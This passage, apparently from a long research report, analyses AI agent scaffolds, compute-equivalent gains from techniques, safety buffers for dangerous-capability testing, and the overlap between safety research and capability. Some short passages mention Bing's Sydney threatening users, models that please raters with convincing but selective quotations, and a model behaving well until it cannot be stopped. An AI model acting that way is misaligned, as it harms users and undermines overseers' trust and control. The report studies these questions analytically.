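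The row for plugins, which gave ChatGPT tools such as a web browser, is the most informative. The researchers picked the tools for each question by hand, so the score includes some human judgement, but GPT-4 did the rest. If a Level 1 question takes five steps, a score of 30.3% implies that GPT-4 got each step right about 79% of the time. At that rate, it would finish about half of three-step tasks. This estimate is crude because GPT-4 failed some questions for lack of a needed ability, such as reading an image, rather than because its errors added up.

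METR adapted the August 2023 release of AutoGPT to its own test system and found that it did noticeably worse than METR's much simpler basic scaffold on the same model. A version of ReAct also did worse than the basic scaffold, and it had performed very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that never finished. METR gives no scores for either program, and adapting AutoGPT may have hurt its performance, but METR concluded that slightly different prompting or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse.

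Later scaffolds got much more out of GPT-4 than AutoGPT did. On the 300 GAIA questions whose answers are private, *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists GPT-4 at 4.0% and AutoGPT at 5.0%, a difference of three questions. FRIDAY, a later agent that also ran on GPT-4, reached 24.3%, and MMAC-Copilot reached 25.9%, so both still failed about three-quarters of the questions.

### Voyager

The strongest evidence that a 2023 scaffold could matter comes from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, May 2023) presented an agent that played the game by having GPT-4 write small programs to control the character. The agent received the game's state as text, so it never had to interpret the picture on the screen.

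Voyager prompted GPT-4 for a next task that suited the materials it had. GPT-4 wrote a program for the task, and the game returned errors, such as needing two more planks. A separate call to GPT-4 then judged whether the task had succeeded and suggested corrections. If four rounds of revision didn't work, the agent moved on to a different task, so it avoided the endless loops AutoGPT got stuck in. Voyager saved successful programs in a library for later use.

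Wang and colleagues also rebuilt AutoGPT for Minecraft, with the same model and error messages as Voyager. On average, Voyager made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds of prompting and AutoGPT after 92, and Voyager made an iron tool after 21 rounds and AutoGPT after 135. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

They then set four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each:

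- Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts, and in 11 without its library.
- AutoGPT succeeded in none, and in 4 when it could use Voyager's library.

Both agents had GPT-4 break these tasks into smaller goals, so the library and the task selection can't explain most of the difference. The most likely cause is the separate check for success, which AutoGPT lacked.

The ablations, which removed one part at a time, also suggest that the scaffold mattered. Without the check, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of item, and with tasks chosen at random it discovered 93% fewer. But a well-designed scaffold could not make up for a weaker model. Voyager discovered 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did.

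In the arithmetic above, the check raises the share of errors the agent catches, and the library turns a many-step skill into a single step. Minecraft suits both methods unusually well because the game reports errors immediately and the inventory shows whether an item exists, while a search for headphones gives no such signal. The comparison also used only three runs per method, and Wang and colleagues tested their rival's design in a setting it was never made for.

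### What changed before agents became useful

By 2025 the same kind of loop gave much better results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports GAIA scores for several models in two general scaffolds:

| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Hugging Face Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 58.2% | not listed here |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 64.2% | not listed here |
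| Claude Opus 4 | 64.8% (high effort) | 57.6% |

Switching scaffolds changed GPT-4.1's score by less than a point and Claude Opus 4's by about seven points, while switching models within the first scaffold changed the score by fifteen points. These tests used the 165 questions whose answers are public, so a model might have seen some answers in training or found them on the web. The comparison with AutoGPT's 5.0% is therefore loose, but contamination would have to be enormous to explain most of a gap that large.

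Developers had changed how they trained the models. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and code, where results can be checked, and the same method works on checkable tasks that require tools. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, could click buttons and fill in forms on web pages. Its model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Developers also trained models to use a fixed format for tool calls, which removed many of the errors that AutoGPT's code had tried to repair.

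Context windows grew from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands, so an agent could keep a whole working session in context. This alone would have prevented the loop in the headphones example. Models also made fewer errors per step and got better at noticing when a command had failed. Because these changes happened together, the scores don't show how much each one contributed.

Programming was an early success partly because an agent can run a test or a compiler to find out quickly whether its work is right, and Minecraft gives similarly quick feedback.

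### How much of the design survives

Anyone who reads AutoGPT's prompt today will recognise most of a modern coding agent in it.

| AutoGPT in 2023 | Coding agents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A loop with commands for files, code and the web | The same loop, often with a plain shell for most of the work |
| A plan in every reply | A to-do list that the agent updates when it needs to |
| Important facts saved to files | Still common, as in Duke's log file for ARC-AGI-3 |
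| Other agents for simple tasks | Sub-agents with their own records |
| A vector database for old notes | More often a text search through files |
| Self-criticism in every reply | Tests, and reasoning that the developer has trained |
| No help from the user | Questions to the user, and requests for permission before risky actions |

The parts of these programs that survived mostly let the model act and look things up. Most of the parts that disappeared were meant to make up for weaknesses in GPT-4, and better models made them unnecessary. AutoGPT became a platform for building automated workflows, and Nakajima moved the first BabyAGI to an archive. Ecosyste.ms counted 178,271 GitHub stars for AutoGPT about three years after its creation, only 17,000 more than it had in its first year.

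### An idea that came before its models

The three dates used for chain of thought also apply to AutoGPT. Its publication date *P* is 30 March 2023. If GPT-4 counts as a suitable model, the models' date *M* is 14 March 2023 and the overhang lasted 16 days. If a suitable model must be able to finish long tasks reliably, *M* falls in 2025, about two years after *P*, and there was no overhang. *Q*, the date when somebody else would have published, is easier to estimate than for any technique covered so far, because Nakajima's agent had appeared two days before AutoGPT. Richards's release therefore brought the basic idea forward by almost no time.

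Tens of thousands of people copied the code, and many had access to GPT-4, but no prompt or plug-in they found made the programs dependable. This is good evidence against the view that building working agents only required someone to think of the idea. However, stars and forks measure interest more than effort, and most people who copied the code probably never changed it.

The evidence is weaker for more specific ideas. Voyager appeared two months after AutoGPT and performed far better with the same GPT-4 because it added a separate check and a library of working programs. FRIDAY scored about five times as high as AutoGPT on GAIA. Running a model in a loop was a common idea in 2023, but good ways to detect errors inside the loop were scarce, and some of them could have been developed earlier.

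The 2023 programs may also have influenced the models that replaced them. They showed developers that customers wanted agents and where GPT-4 failed, and either lesson could have made tool use a higher training priority. But WebGPT had already trained a model to browse the web in 2021, so OpenAI, at least, did not need AutoGPT to get the idea.

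## Counting the gains in training compute and the cost of running them

Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 percentage points, and a searchable log raised coding agents' scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games by 18 points. These figures don't show which technique is the bigger improvement, because a point may be easier to gain on one benchmark than on the other. To compare such techniques in one unit, Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would give the same improvement.

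### From a score to a multiple of compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate *C*′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would reach *p*\*.
4. Divide. The gain is *C*′/*C*.

Step 3 is the hard one because it needs a curve of scores against training compute. Epoch AI has one for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Above about 10²⁴ operations, accuracy rises by around 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute. On that curve, a technique that adds 12 points has a gain of 10, and one that adds 24 points has a gain of 100. In general, adding Δ points gives a gain of 10^(Δ/12). Because Δ is in the exponent, measuring the improvement three points too high makes the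 gain 1.8 times too large.

Davidson and colleagues seldom found such a curve in the papers they drew on, so they looked instead for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that didn't.

Toolformer's results give only a lower bound on the gain in training compute from using tools. Its base model, GPT-J, took about 1.5 × 10²² operations to train, and GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so a model without tools would need more than 20 times GPT-J's training compute to match it on those tasks. The exact gain is unknown because the comparison included no larger model. On the ASDiv word problems, where Toolformer's score was nearly three times GPT-3's, the gain could be 50-fold or 5,000-fold.

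Toolformer did less well on question answering, where GPT-3 stayed ahead. The best plain model it beat on these tasks was Meta's OPT, which has 66 billion parameters and used about 7 times GPT-J's training compute, so the gain is between 7 and 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even with a translation tool, so the gain is about 1.

### The estimates and their costs

Davidson and colleagues also estimated the one-time compute needed for any fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and how many times more inference compute each answer takes.

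| Technique | Comparison behind the estimate | Gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion on GSM8K | over 9 | none | 10× |
| Choosing answers with a verifier | GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on GSM8K | over 26 | 0.05% | 200× |
| LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems | over 10 | none | about 80× |
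| Toolformer | GPT-J beat GPT-3 on three kinds of question | over 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
| InstructGPT | People's preferences between answers | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1× |

The estimates of the compute needed to run each technique come from counting model calls or comparing output lengths. The verifier method generates 100 candidates and then checks each one, which takes 200 runs. LATS tries five actions at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per action, which makes up to 80 calls. In Wei and colleagues' examples, the written steps were up to ten times as long as the answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the techniques they surveyed typically improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30 would, and most needed no extra compute to run.

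The one-time costs include only compute, not human labour. One later verifier was trained on 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps. Training it took about 0.001% of the compute used to train the original model, but at five seconds each, the judgements would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

The 0.31% for InstructGPT is too low. Davidson and colleagues reached it by counting tokens, with 0.14% for learning from demonstrations and 0.17% for reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues report the compute itself in petaflop/s-days, a unit of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations:

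- 3,640 for training GPT-3
- 4.9 for the supervised model, or 0.13% of that
- 60 for the reinforcement learning, or 1.65%

The total is about 1.8%, nearly six times the estimate. The two sources' figures for the demonstrations match, so the whole difference comes from the reinforcement learning. The token count includes only one training pass over each answer, but the procedure also involved writing the answers, scoring them with the reward model and continuing to train on GPT-3's original text, which probably explains most of the gap. The method still uses little compute compared with pre-training, but some of the other one-time compute estimates use the same kind of token count and may also be too low.

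### How far to trust the numbers

The gains of "over 9" and "over 26" are minimums only if the developer of the larger model trained it well. Google trained every PaLM model on the same 780 billion tokens, which was too little for the 540-billion-parameter model. A model with a better balance of parameters and training text would have needed less compute for the same score, so the true gain from written steps could be below 9.

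Davidson and colleagues checked this with scores from a different family of models, comparing sizes of 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight benchmarks, the gain from chain of thought was only between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the estimate was 0.05, which is meaningless because the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one. Yet chain of thought raised the larger model's score on those questions by more than ten points. Most of the seven low values come from benchmarks that need little calculation, where chain of thought barely helps.

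The measure errs in the other direction, giving very large gains, when extra compute does little for a plain model. Google's Minerva is a PaLM model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, a straight-line fit gave this training a gain of 1,700, or 1.2 million with voting over many answers added. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these values implausible. A gain of a million mostly reflects how slowly plain PaLM models improved on MATH as they grew. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for LATS on HotpotQA has the same problem. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 there by 15 points for about ten times the compute, and LATS beat ReAct by 39 points, so the gain would be 10^(39/15), or about 400. That estimate extends a line through two data points far beyond them.

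Some techniques let a model do things that no plain model can do at any size, such as operating laboratory equipment. *C*′ doesn't exist in these cases, so Davidson and colleagues left most agents out of the calculation.

Researchers also choose which benchmarks to report, and they are more likely to compare against a larger model when their method beats it. Each estimate in the table comes from one paper, so the table has the same bias.

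Another weakness of the 3,900 figure for InstructGPT is that it multiplies the results of two comparisons. The version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the supervised model with 175 billion, which gives about 130. A supervised model had beaten a prompted GPT-3 about 30 times its size, which gives 30. Multiplying them compares InstructGPT with a hypothetical GPT-3 of more than five trillion parameters, which is valid only if supervised training helps a very large model as much as a small one. The direct comparison between the small InstructGPT and GPT-3 supports only 130. Both figures are also based on people's preferences, which the training optimised.

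Multiplying the gains of different techniques is even riskier. Written steps, a verifier and tools would together give 9 × 26 × 20 = 4,680. Applied to GPT-J, that would equal 7 × 10²⁵ operations of training, more than three times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Nobody has got performance close to GPT-4's from a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. Many techniques fix the same mistakes, so the second one has less left to fix. On GSM8K, however, the gain from Minerva's extra training was 5 without voting and 6 with it.

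Eli Lifland and Joel Becker tried to extend the survey to forecast how fast such gains grow, as part of risk assessment work for SaferAI. They describe their estimates as very rough and the existing data as insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well techniques combine, and direct tests of dangerous skills instead of an average over tasks. Davidson and colleagues had asked for much the same experiments.

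### When a larger model becomes cheaper

The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the running cost, which can decide whether a technique is worth using. Suppose a company owns a model and wants better answers. It can add a technique with a gain of 10 that makes each answer ten times as expensive, or train a new model with ten times the compute. The assumptions are:

- The existing model has 50 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb 6 × *N* × *D*, its training took 3 × 10²³ operations, about as many as GPT-3's.
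- The new model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The company splits the increase evenly, with √10 ≈ 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Each token it writes therefore costs 3.2 times as much.
- A plain answer is 100 tokens long. At 2 × *N* operations per token, the existing model needs 10¹³ operations for it.
- With the technique, the existing model needs 10¹⁴ operations per answer.
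- The new model gives equally good answers in 100 tokens, at 3.2 × 10¹³ operations each.
- An operation costs the same in training and in use. Labour, delay and the cost of reading the prompt are left out.

The new model saves 6.8 × 10¹³ operations per query but takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so it uses less total compute after about 44 billion queries (3 × 10²⁴ / 6.8 × 10¹³).

A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day would reach that point in about five months. An organisation with a million queries a day would take 120 years, so it should use the technique.

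The same calculation works for other techniques. If a technique has gain *g* and multiplies the running cost by *k*, the break-even number of queries is

*Q* = *gC* / ((*k* − √*g*) × *c*),

where *C* is the existing model's training compute and *c* is the compute for one plain answer. If *k* is no larger than √*g*, the technique stays cheaper however many queries arrive.

| Technique | Gain used | Running cost | Queries before the larger model is cheaper |
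|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, estimate from PaLM | 10 | 10× | 44 billion |
| Chain of thought, lower estimate | 2 | 10× | 7 billion |
| Verifier | 26 | 200× | 4 billion |
| LATS | 10 | 80× | 4 billion |
| InstructGPT | 130 | 1× | never |

The square root in the second assumption has some support from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which found that the compute for generating one token is usually close to the square root of the training compute, though individual models vary a good deal. If the company instead put all the extra compute into parameters, as OpenAI did within the GPT-3 family, each token would take ten times as much compute, and the larger model would always use more compute overall than written steps. Longer answers favor the larger model, and at 1,000 tokens per plain answer every figure in the table would be a tenth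 as large.

The most doubtful assumption is that the two options give equally good answers. A tenfold larger training run improves almost everything a model does, whereas writing out steps improves mathematics and little else. A company could also use the technique on the larger model, or only on the questions that need it. It is therefore best to treat the break-even point as the scale at which running costs begin to dominate.

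### Exchanging training for inference

Villalobos and Atkinson asked more generally how much training compute a developer can save by using more compute for each answer. They fitted curves to published results for several methods and found that the trade-off depends on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
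| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and unlimited attempts, such as code with tests | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The estimates for written steps and LATS fit the first row. The verifier, with a gain of 26 for 200 times the inference, falls between the first and second. The third row is the least certain, because the fitted curve covers only half the range it was applied to. On mathematics problems, accuracy stopped rising after a certain number of attempts.

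Davidson and colleagues report that a 300-million-parameter version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's programming system, beat a 9-billion-parameter version when the smaller model made a million attempts per problem and the larger one made a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times more compute to train. The smaller model used about 33 times more inference compute in total, because it made a thousand times as many attempts and each used about a thirtieth as much compute.

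Like Davidson and colleagues, Villalobos and Atkinson expected little from combining many techniques, since two methods combine well only if they work in different ways. They estimated that a combination could cut training compute by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, except where checking answers takes little compute.

They also estimated that a service sending 1,000 tokens a day to each of 300 million daily users would use about ten times as much compute in a year as it takes to train a model the size of GPT-3. They concluded that companies have a reason to sell models that are cheap to run and to keep expensive versions of the same models for a few customers or their own research.

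Newer data support the general rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, pooled benchmark results for many models and sorted them by training compute and tokens used. To match the GPQA score of models trained with ten times more compute, the smaller models needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Each token from a smaller model also takes fewer operations, so by the square-root rule the difference in operations would be only about 4.6 times, a better trade than he reports. The smaller models in his data may also be newer and better trained, which would make the trade look better than it is.

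In every half-year he examined, scores also stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. The gain per extra token varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times more training compute than gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but the smaller model gained more on the tau2-bench benchmark. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, equates ten times more inference with three to ten times more pre-training. That figure draws partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent support.

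### Reasoning models and agents

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the compute-equivalent gain to models trained to reason at length. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

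Anthropic's models gave a similar result, assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, each accounting for roughly a factor of three. Ord attributed more of o1's gain to longer chains of thought.

The running cost was considerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. With a gain of 10, the break-even formula gives between 5 and 18 billion queries for the imaginary company.

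Epoch AI treats its estimates as highly uncertain because the developers disclose little about which model came from which. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can identify where a photograph was taken, and a creative writing benchmark showed very little. Reasoning training works best on tasks with easily checked answers, and most benchmarks are of this kind, so the average gain probably overstates the benefit for other work.

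Agents are harder to fit into this framework because there is usually no plain model to compare them with. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one scaffold with another. The ARC-AGI-3 results allow this comparison, but only in tokens and dollars. The elaborate prompt with sub-agents used far more tokens than a simple log file for a small gain, while OpenAI's software for preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised the score and made the runs cheaper. The running cost can fall below 1 when a technique stops the model from repeating work.

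Running costs also tend to fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score falls exponentially on science questions, competition mathematics and fixing software bugs. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given level on one broad index of benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 using a weighted average that leaves out one outlying group. Even at the slower rate, a result that costs $100 this year would cost less than $4 next year.

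### A margin for safety tests

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test a model with the best available techniques and treat the result as a lower bound, because later techniques may raise it. Their safety buffer, the gap between the ability level that triggers protective measures and the level that would be dangerous, allows for possible later gains.

A developer can lower the success rate required to pass a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

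A developer can use the compute-equivalent gain to choose the size of the buffer. Suppose that a score of 60% on a test marks the dangerous level, and that scores rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, as they do on GPQA. If the developer expects techniques with a combined gain of 10 to appear while the model is in use, the measures should start at 48%. For a gain of 100 they should start at 36%, and for a gain of 1.5, which is typical of the low estimates for chain of thought, at 58%. The published estimates are thus compatible with a buffer of 2 points or of 24. A technique aimed at the dangerous skill could also produce a far larger gain than average, which is why Lifland and Becker wanted tests of those skills.

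A buffer has to be wide enough to work but not so wide that it restricts harmless models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

Davidson and colleagues think developers may need a smaller buffer if they monitor how customers use a model and can cut off risky uses. This works only while the model stays on the developer's computers. Once anyone can download the weights, or somebody steals them, the developer can't undo the gains from later techniques, so Lifland and Becker argue that risk assessments for those cases should include future gains.

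Developers' written policies were still vague on this point in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one of them 25% for explaining how its assessments account for later enhancements. The policy mentioned a safety buffer but did not explain which enhancements it covered or how the company had chosen the buffer's size. According to the paper, the problem is more pressing with reasoning models because users can often make them more capable just by paying for more inference.

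Testers can at least measure that part of the gap before release. They can raise the token budget until scores level off, and they can pay for hundreds of attempts per task to see what will be affordable in a year or two. The buffer then only has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

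## Safety methods that also raised capability

InstructGPT, which has the largest gain in Davidson and colleagues' table, came out of research on getting AI systems to do what people want. So did OpenAI's first web-browsing model and much of the work on checking a model's reasoning step by step. The work on chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting, STaR, ReAct and Toolformer was meant only to improve results. Safety research therefore supplied a good share of the cheap gains, though probably less than half. That is a lot for a small field, and some safety researchers now wonder whether they made AI more dangerous.

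### Why the two aims overlap

Training a base model to predict text doesn't reward it for telling the truth where the web is wrong, carrying out requests, or showing how it reached an answer. These failures worry safety researchers because people can't supervise a system that ignores instructions or doesn't reveal what it knows, and customers dislike them because the product doesn't work. When a model has an ability but doesn't use it as people want, the same fix satisfies both groups.

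Evaluation is another source of overlap between safety and capability. Many plans for controlling AI depend on people judging a model's answers correctly, even when that is difficult. Anything that improves the judge also improves the verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier could raise performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Suppose a quarter of a model's solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 225 correct and 225 wrong, so half of the accepted solutions are correct. A safety researcher then makes mistakes easier to spot, and the judge accepts only 10% of the wrong solutions. It now accepts 225 correct and 75 wrong, so three quarters of the accepted solutions are correct. The researcher only wanted to let fewer errors through, but anyone who samples until the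 judge accepts a solution is now much more likely to get a correct one. Using the judge's verdicts as a reward in training has a similar effect.

If this account is right, the overlap between safety and capability gains should disappear when the danger comes from something the model already does well, such as explaining how to make a poison. Making the model safer in such cases means withholding help that the user could otherwise get.

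Some of the overlap may come from labeling. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that the label "safety research" often depends on who did the work, and that companies and grant applicants have reasons to apply it to ordinary improvements. There is also a selection effect, because companies adopt and advertise the safety methods that improve their products, and those are the ones outsiders have heard of.

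### RLHF and the release of ChatGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that the simplest plausible alignment strategy is to have people evaluate a model's actions by their likely consequences and train the model towards the actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until nobody could stop it. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in those problems. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people could study where it failed.

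Progress was slow. An early attempt in 2017 used a pre-transformer language model and looked too weak to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. Ryan Lowe then led the work that applied the method to products and became InstructGPT.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought the effect was small because RLHF had mattered little commercially, since training on good examples worked nearly as well, and because others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. He also thought that holding RLHF back would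 have created an overhang, in which people underestimated the models for longer and progress was slower at first and more abrupt later.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he estimated its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which Habryka estimated at $200 to $500 billion a year, making the increase 2% to 5%.

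Christiano and Habryka still differed on how much ChatGPT had sped up AI progress. As a rough calculation, if progress is proportional to spending, spending 2% to 5% more for one year brings later progress forward by 2% to 5% of 52 weeks, or about one to two and a half weeks. Christiano's estimates were close to this, at less than a week if the increase lasted a year and one to four weeks for the whole decision to release ChatGPT. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly toward general intelligence than most AI spending and so count for three to five times as much, which gives 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks. Since he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, its share would be at least four to eight weeks.

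Two of ChatGPT's predecessors give some evidence of how much RLHF contributed to it. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, on the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano described the difference between the two as real but modest. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its training as a conversational assistant, its free and convenient website, and the public's failure to notice how far models had come since GPT-3. Other participants pointed out that OpenAI might have changed more than the training method between the two models. The older model had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had worked on human feedback.

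Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had insulted and threatened users in February 2023. He argued that if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as Gwern guessed, the next best method had produced something no company could sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The episode is weak evidence either way, because the claim that Microsoft didn't use RLHF was a guess.

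Habryka has the stronger argument on one point about timing. The groups using RLHF on language models in 2022 were at OpenAI, at Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, and at DeepMind, where Irving had gone. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no group without these ties published a comparable system. Christiano replied that John Schulman would have done this or something equally good without the safety work. Schulman was a reinforcement-learning specialist, and Christiano believed his team had built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman had safety motives as well.

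But the effect on investment depends on when the public would otherwise have noticed what models could do. Christiano thought that would have happened with GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT brought investment forward by about fifteen weeks at most, and powerful AI by some fraction of that. FLAN and T0 had also shown by 2021 that other groups could train models to follow instructions without RLHF. A speedup of a few weeks therefore looks more likely than one of a few months. The weak point in this argument is that GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, and might have impressed fewer people without it.

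One reply argued that the safety work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most of science consists of doing things sooner than they would otherwise happen, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. That is fair, but a small *Q* − *P* limits both the harm and how much sooner safety researchers could start on the next problem. He did concede a different harm, and thought the best case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all.

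### Answers with sources

To judge a long factual answer, a rater must know the subject or look it up. OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in December 2021, was meant to make this easier. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web with text commands, collect quotations and write an answer that cited them, so that raters could check whether the quotations supported the answer.

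WebGPT first learned to imitate people who had answered questions in the same browser it used. A reward model trained on raters' comparisons then picked the best of up to 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers to the same questions 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were true and informative, both higher than GPT-3's rates.

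A model that only copies its demonstrators would not be expected to beat them, so much of the improvement over them must have come from choosing among many answers. Citations made the raters' choices more reliable. But a citation shows only that a source contains a claim, and a model that learns to please raters may quote the passages that sound most convincing.

Somebody else would have built a system like WebGPT almost at once. Google's January 2022 paper on LaMDA described training the model to consult a search system and base its answers on the results, as part of making a better chatbot. DeepMind followed in March with GopherCite, which quoted evidence for its answers, but Irving worked on that too, so it is weaker evidence that others would have developed the method independently. Judging by LaMDA alone, WebGPT sped up this work by about a month, or perhaps not at all.

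### Feedback on each step

Rewarding only a final answer teaches a model to reach it by any method, including one that people would reject if they saw it. Process-based feedback rewards the individual steps instead. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to get good reasoning out of AI, argued that this is safer because people can supervise steps they understand even when they can't judge the result.

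In November 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, including Irving, used GSM8K to compare feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers. Both kinds improved final answers about equally. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share with a mistake in the steps fell from 14.0% for the previous best system to 3.4%, but only when training included feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. The share of wrong final answers fell from 16.8% to 12.7%. On these easy problems, judging steps therefore had a large safety benefit, while the extra capability it added was close to zero.

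Harder problems gave a different result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used the 800,000 human judgements of steps mentioned earlier to train a verifier. A version of GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and the program then picked one:

| How the program chose | Problems solved |
|---|---|
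| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Verifier trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| Verifier trained on steps | 78.2% |

The two verifiers had different training data, so the gap of nearly six points isn't a clean measure of the value of judging steps, though smaller controlled experiments in the same paper also favored judging steps. Lightman and colleagues presented the method as one where closer supervision improves both safety and performance. The judge in the example above works the same way, since step labels expose flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

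In June 2022, five months before the DeepMind paper, Li, Lin and colleagues independently published a verifier that scored individual steps, with no safety purpose. With it, a Codex model reached 83.2% on GSM8K. The previous best was 74.4%, from PaLM with majority voting. DeepSeek later used a cheaper method, training R1-Zero on final answers and test results alone, and its gains were far larger than any from judging steps. Safety work on step-by-step feedback brought forward a technique that later progress mostly did not rely on.

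### Splitting up the task

Ought's central idea was factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into pieces small enough that someone can answer one without seeing the others. A person who can't check a whole answer may still be able to check every piece. Ought first tested the idea on people, giving each participant a fragment of a problem.

Ought later applied the idea to models. In January 2023 Reppert and colleagues described a procedure in which a researcher inspects the steps of a model's decomposed answer, finds the one that failed and splits it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on identifying the placebo used in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging how well participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about computer-science papers. People diagnosed the failures, so these gains took a good deal of human labour.

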